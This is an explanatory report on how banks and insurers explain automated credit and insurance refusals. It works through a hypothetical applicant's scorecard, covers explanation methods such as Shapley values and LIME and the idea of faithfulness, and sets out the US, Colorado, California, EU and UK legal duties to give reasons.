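# Explaining automated risk decisions to customers of financial firms: legal duties, methods and faithfulness

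## What is an automated risk decision, and what counts as explaining it?

An automated risk decision is a decision about a customer that a bank, lender or insurer bases wholly or mainly on the output of a statistical model. The model uses facts about the customer to produce a risk score, a number that expresses the estimated chance of default, fraud or another bad outcome. The firm compares this score with a cutoff, the score at which its decision changes, for example from approval to refusal. Explaining the decision means telling someone why it came out as it did, though people use the word "explain" for several different things.

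Large American retailers and finance companies adopted credit scoring in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the country's largest banks and card issuers used it, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). The alternative was a loan officer who read the file and often applied a series of hurdles, such as a maximum ratio of debt to income. An application that failed one hurdle might go no further. A scoring system lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. This is cheaper and more consistent, but it makes a refusal harder to explain, because everything in the file contributed a little to the score and there is no single failed hurdle to give as the reason.

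### One application, from record to refusal

Joan, a hypothetical applicant, asks a bank for a $10,000 loan. The bank buys her record from a credit-reporting agency, which gathers information on borrowers from lenders and others. The record covers her loans and cards (balances, limits, late payments), any debts in collection, public records such as bankruptcies, and inquiries from other lenders. The bank's software turns the record into characteristics, the inputs to its model. One of them is utilisation, the share of her card limits that she has used.

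The bank scores her with a scorecard, a simple model that adds up points for each characteristic. To build it, analysts took a sample of past borrowers, some of whom had defaulted (the Federal Reserve gives 1,500 defaults as the traditional minimum), and divided each characteristic into ranges. The usual next step, described in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026), is to give each range a "weight of evidence", which measures how common it is among borrowers who defaulted relative to those who repaid. Suppose 30% of past defaulters had used more than 90% of their card limits, against 10% of the borrowers who repaid. The ratio is 3, so the weight of evidence for that range is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, then finds a coefficient for each characteristic,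 because characteristics overlap and some should count for less when combined with others than they would alone. The coefficient times the weight of evidence, rescaled, gives the points.

According to the Federal Reserve, scorecards typically use eight to fifteen characteristics. Joan's bank uses four. On its scorecard, as on most, more points mean less risk.

| Characteristic | Joan's record | Her points | Best possible |
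|---|---|---|---|
| Debts in collection | One, for $400 | 40 | 90 |
| Card utilisation | 92% | 20 | 75 |
| Age of oldest account | 3 years | 35 | 60 |
| Inquiries in past six months | 4 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | | 130 | 270 |

The bank's cutoff is 160, so it refuses her. Another lender might not, since each one sets its cutoff to suit its own business.

Anyone with this table can work out why Joan failed. Compared with the best possible score, she lost 55 points for high utilisation, 50 for the debt in collection and 10 for the inquiries. She would have passed with either of two changes. Without the debt, she would have scored 180. If she had used less than half of her card limits, which earns the full 75 points, she would have scored 185.

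### The other decisions

Creditors use scores to set the terms and rate of a loan as well as to decide whether to approve it, according to *Credit Scores*, a consumer leaflet from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). A lender that prices this way has several cutoffs, one for each step in the interest rate, so a customer can be approved but miss the cutoff for a lower rate. Credit limits can work similarly. Cooper (2023), in *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus, Credit Scoring, and Related Policy Issues*, describes credit scores as predictors of a variety of financial behaviours, including default. The Congressional Research Service's *Consumer Credit Reporting, Credit Bureaus* (2020) notes that banks also use the data behind these scores to decide whether to open a checking account, and insurers use them to decide which policies to offer and at what premium.

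Fraud alerts come from a different kind of model. Some of these systems measure how much a customer's transactions differ from other people's and raise an alert when the difference is large. Banks also rate customers for money-laundering risk, and a high rating can lead to extra questions, closer monitoring or the closure of the account. The law may prevent the bank from giving the customer any explanation of these money-laundering decisions.

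A person is often involved between the score and the outcome, so "automated" is a matter of degree. In the Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority's 2024 survey of British financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, as the technology news site DIGIT reported. By 2026, 86% of responding firms used AI, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Yet even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, do things like approve customer outcomes. Explaining a refusal therefore still mostly means explaining a model that produces a score.

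### Why nobody can read reasons off a complex model

Scorecards built on logistic regression became the industry standard by the 1990s and remain so in regulated retail lending, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). But machine-learning models also decide hundreds of thousands of credit applications a week, according to *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) by FinRegLab, a US non-profit research centre.

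The main competitor is the gradient-boosted tree model. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether utilisation is above 60% and, if so, whether there is a debt in collection. Each path through the tree ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of small trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors of the earlier trees. The applicant's risk score is the sum of the numbers from all the trees.

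The advantage of boosted trees is that they can weigh an input differently depending on the rest of the file. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that a scorecard gives utilisation of 85% the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. An input's effect can even change direction, as in a simulation they built where the age of the file was favourable or adverse depending on utilisation.

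The same flexibility means that a boosted model has no table giving each input a fixed number of points. Suppose that a debt in collection, by itself, raises Joan's estimated risk by 2 units. High utilisation by itself also raises it by 2, but the two together raise it by 10. The debt accounts for 2 of the 10 if it is added first and 8 if it is added second, and both figures describe the model correctly. A Shapley value averages over the possible orders and gives 5 to each input, but this is a convention chosen by the analyst, and the 5 does not appear in any of the model's trees.

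This problem is worse in neural networks. They pass the inputs through layers of weighted sums and apply a nonlinear function at each layer, so every intermediate value can depend on all of the inputs. FinRegLab notes that the most complicated credit models use hundreds or thousands of inputs, some of which the algorithm itself constructs from the original data. It also notes that some machine-learning models are not much harder to understand than a traditional one. Knowing that a lender uses machine learning is therefore not enough to tell whether it can explain its decisions.

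Overlap between inputs can also hide a factor's importance. Sudjianto and Burakov give the example of two indicators that record the same missed payment. Removing only one of them loses no information, so each looks unimportant even though the missed payment matters.

### Several things called an explanation

If Joan asks the bank to explain, it could respond in at least four ways.

It could describe the model in general, for example by saying that payment history counts most, followed by utilisation. Specialists call this a global explanation. It is true of applicants as a whole but may have little to do with Joan.

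A local explanation covers her particular decision. It is commonly an attribution, which gives each input a share of the responsibility for the score. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of an applicant who learns that being 55 years old contributed 40% towards the rejection. These shares depend on the reference, meaning the customer or group with which the firm compares the applicant. In one simulated case, Sudjianto and Burakov kept the applicant and the model the same and changed only the reference. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and utilisation of 53%. The delinquency was the largest factor when the reference was a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, but card debt was when the reference was passing applicants with more similar payment histories, whose utilisation averaged 27%.

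The bank could also tell Joan what would have changed the outcome, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Such an explanation need not be useful in practice. The bank might tell Górski's 55-year-old that it would have approved someone aged 50, but nobody can become younger. Recourse requires more, because it is the ability to get a better decision by changing things within one's power, such as by cancelling a credit card.

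Finally, the bank could set out the data and the procedure: which records it used, where they came from, who is responsible for the model and how to ask for a human review. This information is a large part of what the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, means by an explanation. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types, and only one, the "rationale" explanation, is chiefly about why the system reached its decision. The others cover responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. The ICO also separates explanations of outcomes, which concern one decision, from explanations of process, which show that the firm built and ran the system properly. A firm could explain its process very well without helping Joan understand the decision about her loan. The guidance may also change, as the ICO's *Explaining decisions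 made with AI* carries a notice that it is under review following a 2025 change in the law.

### Models one can read, and accounts added afterwards

*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* (Hall, Cox and colleagues, 2021) describes the two technical routes to an explanation for lenders. The first is an interpretable model, whose structure shows how each input affects the score. The scorecard is the classic example. Newer examples include short lists of if-then rules and boosted trees constrained so that, say, more missed payments can never improve a score. The second is a post-hoc explanation, which comes from a separate method applied to the model after training.

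LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, shows what "separate" means here. It builds a simple model that imitates the complex one for records similar to Joan's, and an analyst takes the reasons from the simple model. Those reasons describe the simple model and may not hold for the complex model that scored Joan. This problem doesn't arise when the bank reads points from its own scorecard.

The division is less clear in practice. FinRegLab found that some lenders limit a model's complexity in advance, some apply post-hoc methods, and some do both. Whether a model is interpretable also depends on who is reading it. Joan would need either a rule list or a constrained boosted model explained to her. Hall and colleagues think business and legal staff could probably use the rule list directly, but that only advanced practitioners would understand the boosted model.

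### True to the model, and still no help

Faithfulness is the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects how the model behaved for the case explained. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use the word in roughly this sense in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, although they show that formal tests of faithfulness can conflict. The plain definition is enough to see how an explanation, such as one for Joan's refusal, can go wrong.

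Suppose the bank writes that she scored 130 and needed 160. This explanation is faithful but useless to her, because she can't tell from it which part of her record to check or change. Sending her the full formula with all its coefficients would be no more helpful.

Suppose the bank writes instead that she had too many recent inquiries. She did make four, so the explanation would seem plausible to most people who know anything about credit. But it is unfaithful, because the table shows that even with the best possible inquiry record she would have scored 140 and failed. If Joan believes the explanation, she will stop applying for six months and then try again. If the rest of her record is unchanged, she will be refused again.

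Now suppose the bank cites the $400 debt in collection. That reason is faithful, because the debt lowered Joan's score by 50 points and she would have passed without it. But the debt belongs to a woman with a similar name. The Federal Reserve explains that agencies have to match incoming reports to people, and that the reports sometimes have a wrong Social Security number or none, so such a mix-up could happen. The explanation therefore describes the model's decision correctly but relies on a false fact about Joan. It is still the best of the three letters, because it points her to the mistake, which the letter about inquiries would have hidden.

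All of this is easy to check because the scorecard is only a table. With boosted trees, the bank could still rerun the model with Joan's inquiries set to zero and see whether the score changed. But where inputs interact, the result may depend on what else the bank changes, as with the debt that accounted for either 2 or 8.

### Who needs the explanation

Customers want to understand the decision, challenge it if it is wrong and do better next time. For this they need a few specific reasons about their own case, in ordinary language. US law requires lenders to send a similar explanation, called an adverse action notice, when they refuse credit.

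The complaint handler needs more information than the customer does. To review Joan's case, the handler has to see the data that went into the score and how much each item mattered, and be able to explain this to her. A handler who has only a copy of the letter can do little more than repeat it.

A model validator, who tests the firm's models independently of the people who built them, cares less about Joan's case than about the pattern across thousands of customers. Global explanations help the validator judge whether the model relies on relationships that make sense and will hold in a recession. Unfaithful explanations do a different kind of damage here. Shanklin and colleagues describe a developer who uses an explanation to find out why a model made an error. If the explanation is unfaithful, the developer may fix the wrong thing.

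Supervisors, the public bodies that oversee financial firms, need evidence that the validator's work is sound, that the stated reasons are accurate and that the model doesn't discriminate unlawfully. They can inspect a scorecard's table of coefficients, but boosted trees have no equivalent, so supervisors must judge the explanation method as well as the model.

A court may need to know both what the model did and whether the firm was entitled to do it. Górski notes that an attribution showing that age drove a refusal could become evidence for the applicant, but argues that a technical account of a model's workings is never enough in law, because the consumer is owed a justification, meaning reasons that hold up against legal and social norms, whatever went on inside the model. This requires more than faithfulness, but faithfulness is still necessary. A bank could write an excellent justification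 for refusing people with heavy card debt, but it would be irrelevant if the model had refused Joan over somebody else's phone bill.

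## What must a US lender or insurer tell a customer it turns down?

A US bank that refuses Joan's loan application must either give her its main reasons or tell her that she has a right to ask for them. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds a separate duty when a firm has relied on a consumer report, such as the record the bank bought about her. FCRA applies to lenders, insurers, and banks that refuse someone a checking account, but the notice it requires mainly identifies the source of the information. Federal law does not give refused insurance customers a right to specific reasons like the one loan applicants have.

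### When a lender owes a notice

Under Regulation B, a lender takes adverse action if it refuses credit in substantially the amount or on substantially the terms the applicant requested. It also does so if it turns down a request for a higher limit, or closes an account or worsens its terms without doing the same to most accounts of that class. Steps a lender takes because an account is inactive or in default don't count.

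If the bank makes Joan a counteroffer of $6,000 instead of $10,000 and she accepts, it has taken no adverse action. It therefore owes her no reasons, even though her score reduced her credit by $4,000.

An informal question can count as an application. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, gives an example in its official commentary on the notice rules, *Comment for 1002.9*. In the example, a consumer asks only whether she would prequalify for a mortgage. If the lender looks at her information and replies that it would not approve her because of a bankruptcy, it has denied an application and must send a notice.

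The lender has 30 days to notify the applicant, starting when it has all the information it normally considers. If Joan left out something the bank needs, the bank may turn her down because her application is incomplete, or it may write to ask for the missing information. If she doesn't reply, the bank has met its notice duty and need only keep its records, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. But if the bank had enough information and made a decision, it must give the real reasons and can't cite the incomplete application instead.

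The notice must be in writing. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the required contents: the action taken, the creditor's name and address, the relevant part of ECOA, and the federal agency that oversees the creditor's compliance. The lender must also either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can have them within 30 days if she asks within 60. If the lender and the applicant use all the time allowed under the second option, she learns the reasons 120 days after completing her application. This option also requires the customer to ask, and presumably some never do.

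### What counts as a reason

The lender must give the specific, principal reasons for its decision. Regulation B explicitly bars it from citing only its internal standards or policies, or saying only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. The letter that gave Joan only her score and the cutoff would therefore not comply.

The commentary requires that reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". When a lender bases its decision on a scoring system, it may cite only factors that the system scored and may not omit any factor that was a principal reason.

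The letter that blamed Joan's refusal on too many inquiries fails this test. The scorecard counted the inquiries, but the letter leaves out card utilisation and the debt in collection, which lowered her score far more. The letter citing the $400 debt would meet the ECOA standard, provided it also mentions utilisation. The debt belongs to another woman, but the lender scored it, and the standard concerns what the lender scored.

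A lender must also disclose the actual reasons for a denial, even if the applicant can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan, and may not substitute more plausible ones. The commentary's example is the age of the applicant's car.

The commentary does not, however, require a lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". This matters little with a traditional scorecard, since most people can guess what the problem was. It could matter more with a model like the one Sudjianto and Burakov simulated, in which the age of the credit file could count either way. A customer told only "age of credit file" would not know whether her file was too old or too new.

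The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. This advice is easy to follow with Joan's four characteristics, but when a model uses hundreds of inputs, the four largest may account for only a small part of the score, and the lender must still give every principal reason. Neither the regulation nor the commentary specifies how large a share makes a factor "principal".

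Lenders have similar freedom to choose the method. The commentary gives two examples, which compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for either applicants who only just passed or all applicants. Any other method is acceptable if its results are "substantially similar" to those of either example, but there is no test for similarity. Both examples assume that each factor has its own points, which isn't the case in a boosted tree model.

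Many decisions combine a score with human judgement, and here the commentary is stricter than one might expect. The reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed:

- If Joan fails the score, the reasons must be factors in the score.
- If she passes the score and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must be what the officer reviewed, even if the score also took account of the same facts.
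- If her score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal, and an officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both.
- If a single fact triggers an automatic refusal, such as a bankruptcy, the lender must disclose that fact.

To comply, a lender has to record the stage at which it rejected each application. A general account of which factors matter in its model would not be enough.

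### Why the duty exists

Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976, two years after it passed the original act, for two purposes. The first was to deter discrimination. A lender that has to put its reasons in writing will find it harder to refuse someone for her sex or race, and a refused applicant can compare the stated reason with the facts. The second was to help customers learn where their credit was weak and correct any mistake that the lender had relied on.

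The two purposes usually support each other, but not always. Suppose a lender relies on a model and refuses someone because of the age of her car. Disclosing this reason helps deter discrimination by exposing an odd criterion to scrutiny, but it does less for a customer who can't afford a newer car. ECOA still requires the lender to disclose it, because the reasons given must be faithful to the decision. Recourse is a hoped-for benefit, but nothing in the act or the regulation obliges a lender to give reasons that the customer can act on.

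### The separate notice about the credit report

If information in a consumer report contributed to the refusal, FCRA requires the lender to identify the agency that supplied the report. The lender must also say that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. Finally, it must tell the customer that she can get a free copy of the report if she asks within 60 days, and that she can dispute anything inaccurate in it.

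Joan needs both the ECOA reasons and the FCRA notice to contest a phone bill that belongs to somebody else. She learns from the reasons that a debt in collection counted against her, and from the notice who reported the debt and how to object.

Since 21 July 2011, the Dodd-Frank Act has also required the lender to disclose any credit score it used. The Federal Reserve Board (2011) revised the model notices to reflect this requirement. The customer also receives up to four "key factors" that lowered the score, or up to five if the number of inquiries is one of them.

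These key factors are sometimes the same as the principal reasons. Joan's bank refused her on a score it calculated entirely from her credit record, so one table gives both. But many lenders buy a general credit score from an agency and feed it into their own model, along with income and the size of the loan. The key factors then explain the purchased score. If the lender refused an applicant because its model rated her income too low for the loan, the key factors could all be accurate but unrelated to the refusal. The commentary states that neither disclosing the key factors nor telling the customer that the lender used a credit report satisfies ECOA.

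The customer's rights also depend on where a record came from, as PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out for rental history. If a reporting company supplied Joan's rent record, the lender must name the company. If her landlord supplied it directly, the lender only has to tell her that she may ask what kind of information it relied on. If she supplied it herself, FCRA adds no further duty. In all three cases, the lender must give her its reasons under ECOA.

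### Insurance and bank accounts

ECOA covers only credit, so a person refused an insurance policy or a checking account has to rely on FCRA and state law. FCRA's definition of adverse action includes both refusals. For insurance, it also includes cancelling a policy, charging more for it or reducing its coverage.

A new customer has no earlier premium for comparison, so the Supreme Court held in *Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007) that an insurer is "charging more" if the premium is higher than it would have been had the insurer not looked at the credit report. GEICO, one of the insurers in the case, calculated this baseline by substituting a neutral credit score for the customer's own. If both scores produced the same premium, the customer had suffered no adverse action and GEICO owed him no notice, even though a better score would have made the policy cheaper. The choice of baseline can therefore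 determine whether a customer receives a notice, as well as which reasons he is given.

An insurance customer who gets a notice may learn less from it than Joan would. The duty to disclose a credit score applies to scores that predict credit behaviour such as default. An insurer's score usually predicts claims, so it may fall outside the definition. Many states partly fill this gap with some version of a model law from the National Council of Insurance Legislators, which requires an insurer that acts on credit information to give up to four main reasons. A phrase like "poor credit history" is too general to count as a reason.

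Bank accounts have no such supplement. Banks commonly check applicants with specialist agencies that record bounced cheques and accounts closed for unpaid overdrafts. If a bank refuses an account because of such a report, it must name the agency, and the customer can then obtain the report and guess the reason. Neither act generally requires a bank to explain a refusal based only on its own records.

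| Decision | Specific reasons under federal law | FCRA notice |
|---|---|---|
| Loan refused, using a credit report | Yes | Yes |
| Loan refused, using only the lender's own records | Yes | No |
| Insurance refused or made dearer because of a credit report | No, but many states require them | Yes |
| Checking account refused because of a screening report | No | Yes |
| Checking account refused, using only the bank's own records | No | No |

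### How federal policy on complex models has changed

Regulation B's rules on reasons took shape in the era of scorecards, but the CFPB's Circular 2022-03 applied them equally to models that nobody fully understood. CU Times' *CFPB Issues Warning to Lenders Using AI for Credit Decisioning* (2022) reported that a creditor could not excuse itself by saying its technology was "too complicated, too opaque in its decision-making, or too new". A lender that could not state specific and accurate reasons could not lawfully use the model for credit decisions. A footnote in the circular added that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, so a lender that relied on them had to be able to validate the approximation, which might not be possible for some models.

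A year later, the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the checklists that many lenders use. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* sets out Regulation B's ten sample forms, four of which are for adverse action. A lender can tick a reason such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" and post the letter. The CFPB held that the forms are illustrations, and that a ticked reason satisfies the law only if it is specific and is the principal reason for the decision. If a model marked an applicant down for her profession, for example, ticking insufficient income would probably not be enough. The CFPB was particularly concerned about models that use consumer surveillance data, for which the old checklists have no suitable box.

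The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, but Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific principal reasons, and its official commentary still requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors scored. The circulars never had legal force of their own. The CFPB's standard statement, which appears in the same Federal Register pages as its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), was that a circular imposes no legal requirements on outside parties. When the 2022 circular came out, an official of the main credit union association similarly told CU Times that it contained no new interpretations of Regulation B.

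The withdrawal removed the CFPB's only direct statement that a lender must validate a post-hoc explanation. One can still derive that duty from the word "accurately", but a lender can now more easily dispute how much validation is enough.

A larger change followed in April 2026, when the CFPB issued a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, a lender could be liable for a policy that was neutral on its face but harmed a protected group much more than others, unless the policy met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet in a less harmful way. Refused applicants still have a right to the reasons. But if a notice cites a factor that closely tracks race, the applicant can no longer challenge that factor under Regulation B solely because of its effects. She would need evidence that the lender treated her differently because of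 her race, or another law that still recognises claims based on effects.

The Federal Reserve, which supervises many banks but doesn't write Regulation B, has repeatedly raised the subject. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, gave a speech on AI and financial stability in Milan on 16 November 2026. According to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026), he said AI developers were struggling to make their models "explainable, and replicable", and called for reducing the risk that AI reinforces biases in consumer lending. Most of the speech, as Reuters reported it, was about trading, cyberattacks and bank runs. Two days later, PYMNTS reported a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies in unfair lending. Such remarks may influence what bank examiners ask about, but they don't change what a lender must put in its letter.

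### Enforcement over inaccurate reasons

A refused applicant can sue under ECOA for her losses and, in an individual case, for up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Courts were ruling on poor explanations long before machine learning. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court held that the phrase "credit references are insufficient" did not adequately explain why a finance company had refused a car loan.

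An applicant can see from the letter that a stated reason is vague, but can't check whether it is true without the model, the data and the method that picked the reasons. Examiners and state attorneys general can demand those records, so they are more important than private lawsuits for policing inaccurate reasons.

In findings published in January 2025, the CFPB said its examiners had reviewed lenders that used complex credit scoring models and directed them to test whether their methods for choosing principal reasons produced accurate ones. This was supervision, with no trial or penalty, but the examiners were right to focus on these methods. A lender with an excellent model and a well-written letter can still be in breach if the software that selects the reasons for the letter gets them wrong.

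Massachusetts went further in July 2025, when its attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The attorney general alleged, among other things, that Earnest gave inaccurate reasons in denial notices and that its automated underwriting put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, so it is impossible to tell how much of the money was for the notices. Neither the settlement, which sets no precedent, nor the CFPB's findings established how closely an attribution must match a complex model for a court to call it accurate.

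### Colorado's law of 2027

States can add their own duties, and Colorado has done so most directly. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect.

The new act covers technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, that someone uses to make or assist a decision about an individual. This includes tools that most people wouldn't call AI, such as Joan's four-line scorecard. The act applies when the output "materially influences" a decision about lending, insurance, housing, employment or certain other services, which means that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score that a bank compares with a cutoff plainly meets both conditions.

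Suppose that Joan lives in Denver and the bank refuses her in January 2027. It must already have given notice, which can be a prominent public one, that it uses such technology. Within 30 days of the decision it must send her:

- a plain-language description of the decision and of the part the technology played in it;
- simple instructions for obtaining more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used;
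- an explanation of her rights to correct data and to seek human review.

The Colorado act doesn't add a duty to state reasons. A lender might adequately describe the technology's role by saying "A computer model scored your application, and we refused it because of the score", but that would not be an acceptable reason under Regulation B. The act mentions the "principal factors used to generate the output" only as something the human reviewer must be able to see. Colorado's disclosure is closer to what the ICO would call an explanation of data and responsibility. It complements the reasons that federal law requires but would be a poor replacement for them.

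The right to correction covers factual errors in data but not opinions, predictions or scores. Joan can have the $400 debt corrected. She can't demand that the bank change her score of 130, but she can ask it to reconsider its decision after the correction.

The right to human review is more of a change, since ECOA has nothing like it. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the system. But a firm has to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and a lender that refuses thousands of small loans a week might argue that reviewing each refusal is not. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on 2 December that the state had adopted rules from the attorney general that specify when a company may decline a request for review.

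The same rules expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. Federal law offers borrowers less protection here, because Regulation B doesn't treat a lender's response to a default as adverse action. If a servicer uses a model to turn down a borrower in arrears who asks for a payment plan, the borrower may have a right to an explanation in Colorado but not under ECOA.

Lenders wanted the federal notice to count under Colorado law too, and the Colorado act allows this if the notice "also satisfies" the state's requirements. A creditor that sends the ECOA notice, and the FCRA notice where one is due, then need not send a separate Colorado notice. An unmodified federal letter will usually fall short, because Regulation B does not require the creditor to mention a model. The act allows a combined letter to include "a brief statement" that the lender used the technology,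 with instructions for getting more information. The safer reading is that adding this statement is not enough by itself, and that the letter as a whole must still cover everything on the Colorado list.

One disputed point in the rulemaking was how much human involvement takes a decision outside the act. The draft rules of August 2026 presumed material influence in certain circumstances and offered two alternative standards for rebutting the presumption. According to Byte Back (2026), a law blog, one of them would have made it noticeably easier for companies to show that a person had exercised independent judgement, and so to avoid the act. Under ECOA, by contrast, a lender must give its reasons whether a model or a loan officer made the decision.

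An insurer subject to Colorado's existing law on algorithms in insurance counts as complying with the act, although the insurance commissioner may write new notice rules. The act excludes tools for preventing fraud and money laundering. A company may withhold trade secrets but must tell the customer that it has done so.

Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and customers gain no new right to sue. Until 2030, a company that can correct its violation will normally have 60 days to do so before facing action, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. In October 2026 the attorney general's office promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business lobby, objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this promise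 isn't binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Companies have had about a month. With so little time to prepare and such a mild enforcement policy, the first Colorado letters will probably vary in quality.

### Does California reach lenders too?

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's act. The significant decisions they cover include those about financial and lending services, and they give a right to learn about the system's logic, so they seem at first to offer Joan more than Colorado's act does.

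In practice, California's rules will reach little consumer lending. They belong to the California Consumer Privacy Act and share its limits, so many automated systems may fall outside them (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The privacy act exempts personal information that is subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy, and largely exempts the use of consumer reports that FCRA governs. The data in an ordinary loan application falls under one or both of these federal laws. Colorado's act applies to several kinds of data that California exempts (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), and it protects financial privacy only by not requiring disclosures that would break the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. A bank that lends in both states will therefore have to redesign its refusal letters for Colorado, but can probably leave most of its California letters unchanged.

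## What explanation can a customer demand in the European Union and the United Kingdom?

In the European Union, a refused customer's right to an explanation comes mainly from data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, applies to almost any firm that handles personal data, so an insurer or a phone company may have to give the same explanation as a bank. But the GDPR's strongest rights apply only to solely automated decisions, and the customer normally has to ask for the explanation. Two newer EU laws, on consumer credit and on AI, also cover decisions in which an employee took part. The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, and in 2026 replaced the rule on automated decisions with a looser one.

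### The GDPR articles that matter

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

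A decision still falls under Article 22 if an employee simply approves whatever the scorecard produces. Guidelines that the European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be meaningful, so the employee must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. If Joan's bank sends her score of 130 to a loan officer who really does reconsider the file, the decision is no longer solely automated, and she loses the rights that depend on Article 22.

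Articles 13 and 14 require the firm to tell people about automated decisions even if nobody asks. Article 13 applies when the firm collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 applies when it gets the data elsewhere, as a credit bureau does. Both require the firm to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to describe the significance and expected consequences of such decisions for the person. Firms usually do this in a privacy notice, before they have decided anything, so the information can only be general.

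Article 15 lets the person request the same information and a copy of her data, and the firm normally has a month to reply. The wording about logic is identical, but by the time Joan uses Article 15, the bank has already refused her, so it can explain how the logic applied to her.

Lawyers disputed for years whether this amounted to a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The GDPR mentions such a right only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the regulation but creates no rights by itself. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), settled the dispute in 2025. It first had to determine who makes the decision when one company calculates the score and another rejects the customer.

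### When the bureau's score is the decision

The dispute came from Germany, where the credit bureau SCHUFA keeps data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv). In July 2018 a customer with no missed payments on record applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused her, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

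She asked SCHUFA for an explanation. It told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information to the lenders, who made the decisions.

On that view, she had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA did not have to explain its logic because it had made no decision. The bank, which had made the decision, had only bought the score and generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

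In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU closed this gap by reading Article 22 broadly. The court set out three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" is wide enough to include calculating a probability. SCHUFA's calculation was clearly automated. Its effect was significant because, on the German court's findings, a bank that received an insufficient score refused the loan in almost all cases. A bureau therefore makes an automated decision itself when another company "draws strongly" on the score it produces.

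This gave customers a right to an explanation from the bureau. It also put the bureau's business in doubt. The CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, so a bureau now needed one of the three exceptions to score people at all. SCHUFA's best hope was section 31 of the German data protection act, but the German court doubted that it was enough, because it regulated the use of scores, not their creation. A German law published in May 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) deletes section 31 and adds section 37a on scoring, which applies from November 2026, according to vzbv.

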